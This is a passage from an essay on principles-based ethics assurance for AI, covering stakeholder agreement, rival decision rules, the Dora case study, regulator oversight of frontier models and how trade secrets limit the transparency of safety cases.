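A distribution that meets these two conditions still needs agreement, which JG5 covers. A multidisciplinary team and the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust, go through the matrices together using reflective equilibrium. They adjust their judgements and principles to fit each other, and propose changes to the service until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to endorse it.

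Suppose the drivers' representative says it is wrong for drivers to pay for other people's cheaper journeys. A passenger agrees but rejects the general principle that nobody may lose income to a new technology, because it would have kept horse-drawn cabs on the streets. They settle on the narrower principle that the council should not wipe out an investment it required people to make. A council officer points out that only 120 of the 200 drivers bought licences, while the other 80 rented theirs. The group proposes to compensate the 120 and offer retraining to anyone who wants it. By now the participants have revised the principle and the plan, and the drivers' representative may have softened the original judgement.

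The paper sketches a consensus with several conditions. The council publishes air-quality data and re-evaluates the service if quality falls below an agreed threshold. The city alters the streets for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians, residents are consulted again about changes to their daily habits, and the drivers get adequate compensation. The developers and the operator also guarantee "user privacy". But the paper's list of risks includes filming pedestrians, who are not users, and the sketch doesn't guarantee their privacy. Even careful authors can overlook a group when moving from the matrices to the final agreement, so it is worth checking every condition against the table.

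The political philosopher John Rawls used reflective equilibrium to work out general principles of justice. A person can use it alone to make their own beliefs fit together, but PRAISE needs agreement between people, which is much harder to get. A driver and a commuter could each reason consistently and still disagree about whether cheaper travel is worth the loss of 200 livelihoods.

The parties to the discussion will also have unequal power. Porter and colleagues worry that those with "the deepest pockets" will keep rejecting any distribution that does not favour them. They recommend that the most vulnerable groups be well represented and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

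### What nobody could reasonably reject

The underlying standard is that a use of AI is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Some people will object to almost anything, so only reasonable objections count.

It belongs to the social contract tradition, in which a rule is justified if free and equal people would agree to it. Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a passenger, a taxi driver or a child crossing the road would be careful about how the service treats each of them. T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are but assumes they want terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Porter and colleagues prefer Scanlon's version for practical use, because a taxi driver can't really forget being a taxi driver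 but can be held to a shared goal.

By this standard, a driver could not reasonably demand a ban on robotaxis just to keep fares high, because that would put the driver's income above everyone else's money and safety. But the driver could reasonably object to losing their livelihood so that strangers can save £3 a trip, if nobody offers them anything in return.

The BIG argument describes the goal differently. In that template, Habli and colleagues want trade-offs to be "justified, understood and accepted" by affected stakeholders or their representatives, and they give regulators as an example of representatives. This sounds like actual acceptance, whereas PRAISE relies on a hypothetical agreement among reasonable people. The two can come apart in both directions:

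- Residents vote for the robotaxis in a consultation, but nobody has told them that the cars film their front doors. They have accepted the service, though they could reasonably reject it.
- The owner of a car park opposes every version of the service because it would mean fewer customers. The owner will never accept it, but the objection may not be reasonable.

An author should therefore argue separately that people accept the service and that nobody could reasonably reject it. Evidence for the first claim could include consultation results and a regulator's approval. For the second, the author has to give each group's best objection and answer it. If a case relies only on hypothetical agreement, the developer decides which objections are reasonable, and developers will tend to find their critics unreasonable. Actual acceptance, on its own, is no better than the information and bargaining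 power people had when they accepted. A regulator's approval does not fully solve this. A transport regulator, for example, may have no duty to protect drivers' incomes, in which case its approval does not amount to the drivers' consent.

### Rival rules for the same choice

PRAISE is only one way to decide. To compare it with others, suppose that the robotaxi company can use street video to improve how its cars detect pedestrians, and that 50,000 people live and walk in the area. All the figures are invented.

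| Option | Pedestrians injured a year | Extra cost a year | Video the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven taxis only | 12 | None | None |
| A. Delete all video after each trip | 10 | None | None |
| B. Keep clips of near misses, faces blurred | 7 | £0.9 million | A few minutes a day |
| C. Keep all street video for a year | 6 | £1.8 million | A record of nearly everyone's movements |

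**Cost-benefit analysis** puts a price on everything and picks the option with the largest net gain. If preventing an injury is worth £400,000, moving from A to B adds £1.2 million in safety benefits and costs £0.9 million. Moving from B to C adds only £0.4 million in safety benefits and costs another £0.9 million. The company should therefore choose B, even before anyone puts a price on privacy. One advantage is that a critic can change a number and see whether the answer changes. The main weakness is that the method ignores who gets the gains and losses, so it could justify starting the service with nothing for the taxi drivers.

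**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** favours safety because a company can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case in which the judge weighed the risk against the employer's sacrifice in money, time or trouble. No fixed ratio counts as gross, but if the limit is three, the company has to choose C, because moving from B to C costs 2.25 times what it gains.

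The answer changes once residents' privacy counts as part of the cost. If each of the 50,000 residents would pay £10 a year to avoid a record of their movements, C costs another £0.5 million, the ratio rises to 3.5, and the company can stop at B. The tipping point is £6 per resident, so the decision depends on whether a year of not being traceable is worth more or less than that. Surveys of what people would pay for privacy are unlikely to be precise enough to settle this. An author using ALARP should at least report the tipping point, so that readers can compare it with their own valuation.

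**Fixed priority for safety** selects C, since six injuries are fewer than seven. Its strength is that the company cannot use other benefits to justify an extra injury. But the rule sets no limit on how much other values can be sacrificed, so it would require a camera in every hallway if that prevented one more injury. A milder version sets a limit on harm and lets other values decide among the options that meet it. If the limit is seven injuries, B and C both qualify and B is chosen for privacy, but if it is six, only C qualifies. Most of the moral judgement then goes into setting the limit. Accepting these drawbacks makes sense for catastrophic risks, but it makes less sense for choosing between six injuries and seven.

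**The EU expert group's rule** is mainly about procedure. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked developers to acknowledge trade-offs explicitly, assess them by the risk they pose to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. The decision-maker is accountable for the decision and should keep reviewing it. If there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form. This resembles the default in PRAISE, but the expert group left "acceptable" largely undefined, whereas JG3 at least describes some arrangements that are not acceptable. The group also held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. The robotaxi company could probably choose either B or C under this rule if it gave honest reasons.

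Christopher Burr and David Leslie developed **bottom-up ethical assurance**, which Habli and colleagues name as an alternative to their own approach, PRAISE. The PRAISE template already contains the main claims, whereas a bottom-up approach lets affected people help design the structure of the argument. The residents might refuse to discuss how long the company keeps its video and start instead from the goal that nobody can trace a resident's movements. That goal would rule out C. It might also lead to an option that the company had not considered, such as paying for a raised crossing at the junction with the most near misses.

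Parents whose children use that junction might write a different goal, so the result depends on who takes part. Regulators would also find it harder to compare cases if every city organised its argument differently. *Fair by design* (2024) describes an open-source tool called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. Affected stakeholders can use it, but it may mainly interest developers. A bottom-up process can still lead to a common template. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, its team held stakeholder events in 2022 and then co-developed a reusable argument pattern for explainability in such products. Porter and colleagues call PRAISE a hybrid because stakeholders are supposed to help fill in the fixed template and may end up revising it.

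PRAISE does not automatically settle the choice between B and C either. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and does not add up many small ones to outweigh a large one. Comparing outcomes this way favours C, because someone whom a car injures under B but not under C has a far stronger complaint than any resident whose walk to the shops is recorded and stored.

Before the year begins, nobody knows who that person will be. If all the pedestrians are residents, C lowers each one's risk by one in 50,000, but each would certainly lose some privacy. Many people could reasonably refuse that trade, which favors B. Philosophers who accept Scanlon's general approach disagree about which comparison is right. The case for comparing chances is fairly strong when everyone faces much the same risk, but weaker if most of the injuries happen to children at one junction, because other people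 would then get the privacy while those children bore the risk. An author who chooses B should say that the argument relies on chances and show how evenly the risk is spread.

### Missing measures, deadlock and missing context

The matrices need measurements that often do not exist, which Porter and colleagues call the main practical limitation of PRAISE. They say it is an open question how to measure psychological harm, lost privacy, constraints on autonomy and non-financial benefits, and where to set thresholds for tolerable risk. There may also be no record of conditions before the system was introduced. They suggest noting the uncertainty in the matrices and considering it during the discussion. This is sensible, but people in the discussion are still likely to give more weight to a hard number such as "seven injuries" than to "residents feel watched", even if the second problem affects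 far more people.

Different kinds of value would be hard to compare even with better measurements. A clinician's professional skill and a patient's health have no common unit, and neither do privacy and a broken leg. People still make such comparisons, as when they choose between a better-paid job and a shorter commute. They can often say that one loss is much worse than another without saying how many times worse. That may be enough to reject a lopsided distribution, but it will not settle a close choice like the one between B and C.

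The participants may also never agree. The paper has no fallback procedure for deadlock, and without agreement the author can't support JG5 or the claims above it. In effect, any group with a reasonable objection can keep things as they are. This protects the taxi drivers but leaves pedestrians at greater risk. In the invented example, human-driven taxis injure 12 pedestrians a year, so each year of deadlock means five more injuries than under B. Pedestrians therefore have a reasonable objection to not deploying. An author can address this by giving the existing service its own rows in the matrices. The participants would then have to justify delay to the pedestrians as well as deployment to the drivers.

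Agreement is even harder to reach when more groups count as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether the people affected include those who mine minerals for the cars, workers who label images for the detector, and future generations. They warn that leaving such people out to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia". A robotaxi company cannot realistically negotiate with every mine in its supply chain, but it could list those groups in the matrices, say what it knows about them and explain why it stopped where it did.

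General-purpose models create a more basic problem because PRAISE assumes an intended purpose and context. The robotaxi company can name its streets, passengers and competitors, but Habli and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose models rarely specify a context. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that the complexity of these systems can exceed the context-specific limits of established assurance methods. One of their examples is a language model that explains an autonomous car's decisions as it drives. A robotaxi company that used such a model could fill in the matrices for that purpose. The model's developer could supply test results but would not know which passengers might rely on a wrong explanation.

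This does not excuse a company that both develops a model and runs the chatbot built on it. The company may be unable to write a single matrix for everything its users do, but it could write one for a particular safeguard. For a monitor that looks for threats of violence, the groups would include possible victims, wrongly flagged users, and the staff who read the chats. Each safeguard would need its own matrices, and someone would still have to check whether the same users lose out under several safeguards.

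### What happened when a team used it

York presents only one real application, Dora, an automated voice assistant that phones hospital patients for routine clinical conversations, most often after cataract surgery. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results when 12 trusts in the British National Health Service had commissioned Dora. In a review of 742 completed calls, 445 patients (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

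Three of the six authors work at York and had helped create PRAISE, and the other three work at Ufonia, which makes Dora. They went through the argument in four workshops and considered patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer.

Kaas and colleagues found no clear case of a problematic role, but this assumed that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue". Patients could hang up, but they had limited opportunity to give informed consent. Individual clinicians generally had no say in whether their hospital used Dora. They could intervene before it received a list of patients, but less easily once the calls were under way. Kaas and colleagues identified a trade-off, because letting clinicians step into any call would reduce the benefit of a system that can phone 80 patients at once.

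Clinicians turned out to be the group to worry about most. If Dora takes the easy cases, clinicians may have more time for skilled work, or they may see only difficult patients and burn out faster. Trainees could lose practice in routine conversations. Clinicians might also be blamed for the mistakes of a system they did not choose and could barely control. The team judged that the existing safety work had considered risks to patients, providers and the developer more thoroughly than risks to clinicians. This is the best evidence so far that the matrices can reveal something useful, since safety engineers could easily have focused on missed complications and overlooked clinicians.

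Some patients could also lose out, including people who do not speak English as a first language, have more complicated needs or dislike using the phone. But in one cataract service, average follow-up time fell from six weeks to a target of three to four after Dora was introduced, so the hospital may have had more capacity for patients who could not use it. Like the wheelchair users who get cleaner air but can't board the robotaxi, these patients may benefit from a system that excludes them, but the benefit does not make the exclusion fair.

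The team proposed letting patients choose a call from a human, or giving them a number to ring with concerns. It also suggested that providers or the developer reinvest some of their gains in people and infrastructure, and that providers clarify who is responsible when something goes wrong. Porter and colleagues had listed concrete adjustments like these as one sign of success. But the paper reports no results from putting the proposals into practice, so it is unknown whether they would have made clinicians or patients better off.

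The workshops tested the matrices much more than they tested agreement. Kaas and colleagues had not yet included patient representatives, regulators or a wider group of frontline clinicians, but planned to do so next. The people who reached reflective equilibrium had designed either the method or the product. To their credit, they raised a problem that was awkward for the product, but a clinician facing a negligence claim might have found the proposed adjustments much less adequate than they did.

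In August 2026 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still named Dora as the only application. Teams may have used the pattern without publishing the results, but in 2025 Habli and colleagues were calling for more case studies of safety cases for real AI systems. The no-deployment default is also untested in practice, because the Dora team found no problem serious enough to trigger it.

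## Giving regulators and affected people a say

No patients took part when the Dora team worked through its ethics argument. A company that wants to involve patients or other affected people has to decide who takes part, when, with what information and with what power.

### Who, when, knowing what, and able to do what

A developer still has to choose participants from the list of affected stakeholders. A random sample of the public suits a question such as how long a chatbot company should keep ordinary chats, because nearly everyone has a similar stake in the answer. It works badly when a decision burdens some groups much more than others. In the invented robotaxi town, where one person in ten uses a wheelchair, a random panel of 20 would include about two wheelchair users, and the other 18 could outvote them when choosing between designs that injure different people. For that decision,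 the company should invite representatives of each group and report their views separately. Some groups, however, have nobody to represent them. People whom a monitor wrongly flags have no association, and most never learn that they were flagged.

Early consultation matters because options become harder to change later. Residents who hear about the robotaxis' cameras while the company is still choosing can suggest a raised crossing instead. Once the cars are on the road, the company has already spent the money, and residents can only accept or object. But early consultation misses harms nobody foresaw, so people also need a way to raise problems after launch.

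Participants need roughly the same information as the developer, including which options the developer rejected and why. A panel told only a monitor's false-alarm rate will probably worry less than one also told how many people the monitor wrongly flags. Someone outside the company should therefore check the briefing before the panel sees it.

The powers a developer can offer differ a great deal:

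- **Comment.** People give their views, and the decision-maker reads them. In better schemes it also has to answer.
- **Consent.** Each person decides for themselves. This works only if one person can refuse without changing the system for everyone else.
- **Veto.** A group or an official body can stop the decision for everybody.
- **Appeal.** Someone challenges a decision after it has affected them, such as a ban from a chatbot.

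The user of the dressing robot can consent to its camera, but a pedestrian cannot realistically refuse to be filmed by a robotaxi. Consent is also unworkable when a safeguard, such as monitoring for violence, exists to stop the person who would refuse it. A chatbot company can still let users appeal a ban, and let a panel or regulator decide whether the monitor should exist.

### Why developers' own weighting is not enough

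Developers know their system better than anyone, and many think hard about its effects. But they also collect the revenue and rarely bear the worst of the risk. Even a developer with no conflict of interest could weigh the trade-offs wrongly, because its priorities may differ from those of the people its system affects.

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important values from a list of 12. They then rated the importance of particular values in four settings: predicting disease, predicting who will repay a loan, matching advertisements to viewers and recommending films. Finally, they said which value a product team should put first when two conflict, such as safety and transparency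 or autonomy and safety.

On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They chose fairness more often than the representative sample, which put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. A company that polled its own engineers could therefore give privacy and safety less weight than the public would, and fairness more. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. Liberal-leaning people prioritised fairness more than others, but people who reported experiences of discrimination did not, so a developer can't safely guess a group's priorities from its history.

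The survey does not show that the public is right. Practitioners may care more about fairness because they have seen more biased models. The results also predate ChatGPT, and none of the four settings involves a general-purpose model or a catastrophic risk. Jakesch and colleagues warn that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but can't replace ethical reasoning.

People may also answer differently when they have time to think. Luo and colleagues, whose participants wanted stricter fairness limits than experts use, met each of the 26 in person. A researcher guided them through a prototype that used data on 1,000 loan applicants. They had to choose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each and how large a gap to tolerate, and they explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

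The data covered 20 characteristics, only two of which, age and gender, had legal protection. Participants considered far more than those two. They also chose different measures for different characteristics, and some preferred to design their own measures. Nearly half of existing studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single measure, according to Luo and colleagues. The participants' answers are decent evidence against the claim that lay people cannot handle the technical choices. But the subject was familiar, each participant had a researcher to help, and no bank had to act on the answers.

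Citizens' juries give people even more time. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days on the trade-off between an AI system's accuracy and its ability to explain its decisions. They compared three systems, ranging from a less accurate one that was easy to explain to a more accurate one that could not explain itself. They considered the use of AI to diagnose strokes, match kidneys to transplant patients, shortlist job applicants and select offenders for rehabilitation.

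Jurors favoured accuracy for the two medical uses, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis can do great harm, while an explanation can help a rejected applicant improve the next application and help people spot bias. Van der Veer and colleagues, who reported the results in 2021, concluded that the public may value explanations in healthcare less than professionals often assume.

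Thirty-six people can't represent a whole country, and the organisers had fixed the three systems in advance, so jurors could not ask for one that was both accurate and easy to explain. But the same jurors ranked values differently for medical uses than for other uses, which is a good reason not to copy a general ranking into a safety case.

### How other industries do it

The industries that developed safety cases already involve affected people in different ways.

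| Scheme | Who takes part | Stage | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas in the UK | Safety representatives elected by the workers | While the operator writes, revises or reviews its safety case | Comment on the case, inspect the installation and contact government inspectors |
| High-rise housing in England | Residents | While people live in the building | Comment on how the landlord involves them, ask for safety information and complain to the regulator |
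| Nuclear reactor designs in the UK | Anyone | Before regulators approve the design | Comment and get an answer |

UK offshore workers gained elected safety representatives in 1989, the year after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The operator must consult them on its safety case and summarise the consultation in it. The representatives cannot veto the case, but the operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. Norwegian law goes further and lets a safety representative halt work that poses an immediate danger until the regulator decides on the matter.

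It is hard to say how much difference the British representatives have made, because safety cases and a new regulator arrived within a few years of them. Their dependence on the industry for their jobs also weakens their position. Contract workers have long complained that people who raise safety concerns may not get another trip offshore.

Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the person responsible for a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall must write a safety case report, consult residents on a strategy for involving them, and run a complaints system. Residents can take unresolved safety complaints to the regulator. This addresses a failure at Grenfell Tower, where residents had complained about fire safety for years before the fire but had no effective way to take their complaints beyond their landlord. The regulator only began calling buildings in for assessment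 in 2024, so it is too early to say whether residents' complaints make buildings safer.

The public can comment on a reactor design before anyone builds it. During the UK's Generic Design Assessment, the company publishes its safety documents with sensitive material removed and answers comments from the public. The Environment Agency also holds a formal consultation before it decides. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies standard designs by making a rule, so it has to invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Regulators and companies don't have to change a design because the public dislikes it, and there is little published evidence that comments have led to changes. But answering comments does force the company to put its reasons in writing.

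Most people in these schemes can only comment or complain, but someone who can refuse approval hears what they say. Frontier AI companies could copy the consultation fairly easily. However, a panel of chatbot users that can only advise the company would have less influence than a group of offshore workers, unless a regulator reads the panel's advice and can stop the release.

AI companies also have a workforce that resembles the offshore one. Engineers see failed tests and skipped checks before outsiders do, and reviewers who read flagged chats know how often the monitor is wrong. A developer could let these workers elect representatives, whom it would consult on each safety case. This would add inside knowledge, but it would not represent users or the public.

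### When a regulator can consent for the public

A developer can't consult everyone who might die in a pandemic started with an AI model's help. Somebody, usually a regulator, has to decide about such risks on the public's behalf, as the BIG template allows.

Whether that choice is legitimate depends on the regulator. Its legal duties must cover the interest at stake. It must be independent of the company and of politicians who gain from the company's success, or it may come to serve the interests it should be checking, a problem known as capture. It also needs enough expertise to test the developer's claims, a right to see the system and its records, and the power to refuse. The public must be able to find out what the regulator decided and hold someone responsible. No real regulator fully meets these conditions, and the bodies that oversee frontier AI fall short in different ways.

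### The EU AI Office has powers but few staff

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Developers of the most advanced models must address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as threats to fundamental rights. The Office's mandate therefore covers more than most frontier safety cases do, and it could reasonably ask how a safeguard affects privacy or fairness.

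The EU's AI Office used its investigatory powers under the AI Act within weeks of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

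*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has only 36 staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In mid-September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German summary of a Heise report. Until these environments are ready, the Office will probably have to rely heavily on developers' own evidence.

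Affected people have little access to the AI Office. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the Office's complaints tool, which accepts reports about AI systems but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain about those duties, and an insider can report a problem anonymously. An ordinary user who thinks a model's safeguards invade her privacy can use neither channel, though she may still have a case under data-protection law. If the Office is going to consent on her behalf, she should be able to tell it what she objects to.

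### The UK institute can lose access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more experience of testing frontier models, but it tests them before release only because developers have agreed to let it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access. This was the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

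Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. It had also said it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times. British officials feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI, Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

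Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the models released that week as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official explained that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

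It is less clear whether the same policy explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, but Business Standard had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation for leaving AISI out.

The American argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in software, a government with early access can repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But British hospitals also have software flaws to repair, and AISI is a government tester, not a customer. Models can also harm people in other countries before they are released there, or even if they never are. Business Standard notes that an OpenAI model got into files on an Australian government website. People outside the United States therefore bear some of the risk, but a US review has no duty to represent them.

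The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. LBC, citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House reversed its policy in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan then announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked about future access, he said that people who rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

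He is right, and this affects how much an author can claim. A minister obtained this access by lobbying, and another government could end it with a phone call. An author who cites AISI's testing in a safety case should name the exact model and state when the institute had it and what it could examine. If the institute did not get the model, the author should say so and explain why. Even when AISI does test a model, its testing does not amount to consent, because it has no power to refuse a release.

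### The secret American framework

The US government reviews some frontier models before release under a voluntary framework that it says it completed on 1 August 2026 but has not published. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This is the plaintiff's account, and the secrecy makes it hard to check how voluntary the reviews are in practice.

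Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government's first release contained 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director said that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure.

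Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. One is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another 28 identify "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cites as the document covering the framework's legal authority. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds.

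The White House also defends the secrecy more generally, arguing in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that security tests may contain classified information and that it does not have to "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, replies that secret terms and criteria are "fertile ground" for corruption and avoidable mistakes.

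Each side is right about part of the material. The exact tests could help an attacker, and a list of companies with early access would show hackers whom to target. The legal basis for the reviews and the rules for joining them seem much less likely to endanger anyone. A judge can examine withheld records in private, which may be the best available check on the government's claims.

The centre that does much of the testing has also become less independent and less open. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says the centre, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians will soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope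 closer ties to the White House will bring it more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House has since replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director whose office withheld the records, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

If a developer is allowed to say what the testers did and found, it can still cite a US review as evidence. But it can't present the review as the public's consent, because the public doesn't know what the reviewers were asked to approve or what standard they used.

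### Slow, token or dominated by the powerful

Consultation takes time, and delay can hurt people, as it did the pedestrians in the invented robotaxi example. Frontier developers also release models too often to hold a full consultation on each one. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by consulting on policies that apply to many models, such as when staff may read a chat. A standing panel that already knows the subject can then look at exceptions within days. In an emergency, the developer can act first and let the measure expire after, say, 60 days unless the panel has reviewed it, since companies are usually slow to review measures that suit them.

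Consultation can be token. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American specialist in citizen participation, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder and classed consultation as a form of tokenism because it gives people no assurance that anyone will act on their views. A developer can answer this criticism by publishing what participants asked for, what it changed in response and why it refused the rest. If it has held ten consultations and changed nothing, it may have anticipated what people wanted, but it probably isn't listening.

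Recorded dissent helps here too. Suppose a panel of nine reviews the monitor for violent threats, and two members object. The safety case could include this entry:

- Claim: it is proportionate for staff to read flagged chats.
- Dissent: two members, both from mental-health charities, say that people in distress will stop writing honestly.
- Developer's answer: staff see only chats that a second automated check has also flagged.
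- Unresolved: nobody has measured how many users now say less.

Reporting only that "the panel supported the monitor by seven votes to two" would be accurate but would leave out the most useful thing the panel said. A regulator can also see from the entry that the developer's answer does not fully meet the objection, since users who fear being read may not care how many checks come first.

Powerful groups can dominate a consultation. A company that chooses the participants, writes the briefing and runs the meeting can get almost any answer it wants. An independent chair should control the agenda and invite the expert witnesses. The chair should serve a fixed term so that the company cannot remove them for being inconvenient. Paying participants makes it easier for low-paid workers, such as hospital cleaners, to attend, and separate sessions let patients speak without their doctors in the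 room.

Some participants besides companies are also powerful. A taxi drivers' association can send a lawyer to every meeting, while pedestrians whose injuries the system might prevent don't know they should attend. The chair may need to appoint someone to argue for them.

A well-organised group could use a veto to block a change that would save lives. A reasonable compromise is to let the group's representatives suspend a decision and send it to a regulator, who must give reasons for overruling them. Norway's offshore safety representatives have something close to this power when the danger is immediate. The compromise works only if the regulator is independent and has a right to the evidence, and the UK institute cannot currently count on both.

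## Why openness about safety collides with trade secrets

Regulators and panels of affected people can check a safety case only if they can read what data the developer used, how it tested the model and how each safeguard works. Competitors would like to read the same information. Some of these details are trade secrets, which lose their legal protection once they are public.

Developers have a fair reason to be cautious about publishing, because they can release a redacted passage later but can't take back a published one. This is a weaker reason to withhold details from a regulator that has to keep them confidential.

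### What makes safety information a trade secret

Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The company must keep it secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and it must be commercially valuable because competitors do not have it. At an AI company, trade secrets could include a model's architecture, its training data, the amount of computing power behind it and even the fact that the company is working on a particular capability.

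Knowledge of what does not work can also be a trade secret. Suppose a developer spends six months finding out that a method of training models to refuse dangerous requests fails when users switch between two languages. A competitor that doesn't know this may spend six months learning the same thing, or release a model that relies on the method. The finding is valuable to the developer because it is secret, but it is also one of the most useful things a safety case could contain.

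Specific information is easier to claim as a trade secret than general information, because a competitor can copy it directly. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) compares a recipe with a general description of a product. A developer that says "We remove documents about weapons from the training data" reveals almost nothing, for example, but the software that picks out those documents, with its settings and the list of sources it rejected, could save a competitor months of work. A bad test result that would only put customers off is a weak candidate for trade secret protection, since a competitor can't build anything with it.

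AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets because copyright and patents protect their work poorly. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) argues that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, come from a mathematical process and so lack the human authorship that copyright requires. Patent law excludes abstract ideas, which can include new algorithms. Much of the progress in AI also comes from better data, more computing power and know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it.

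Hattingh gives an example of how protecting trade secrets can strip a safety document of useful detail. A developer invents a highly efficient way of testing models, and a competitor could work out the whole procedure from its basic premise. The developer may therefore redact all of it and still comply fully with a transparency law. Readers learn that the developer tested the model and found no serious flaws, but not how thorough the testing was.

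That gap can change how much a clean result should reassure readers. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the procedure never raises a false alarm. If the procedure finds such flaws 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%, even though the published sentence is the same.

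The developer could recover some of this without revealing the premise by planting 20 flaws in a test model and reporting that the procedure found 18. Readers would still have to trust that the planted flaws resemble real ones. Hattingh also warns that outsiders sometimes need "deep access" to databases or model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

### Competitors, attackers and dangerous knowledge

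Developers often list three reasons for withholding safety information as if they were one. Each reason excludes different people.

| Reason for withholding | Example from a safety case | Who should not see it | How long the reason lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | A cheaper way to test a model | Competitors | Until competitors work it out or no longer want it |
| Security against attackers | The wording that gets past a threat monitor | People who want to evade the monitor | Until the developer fixes the weakness |
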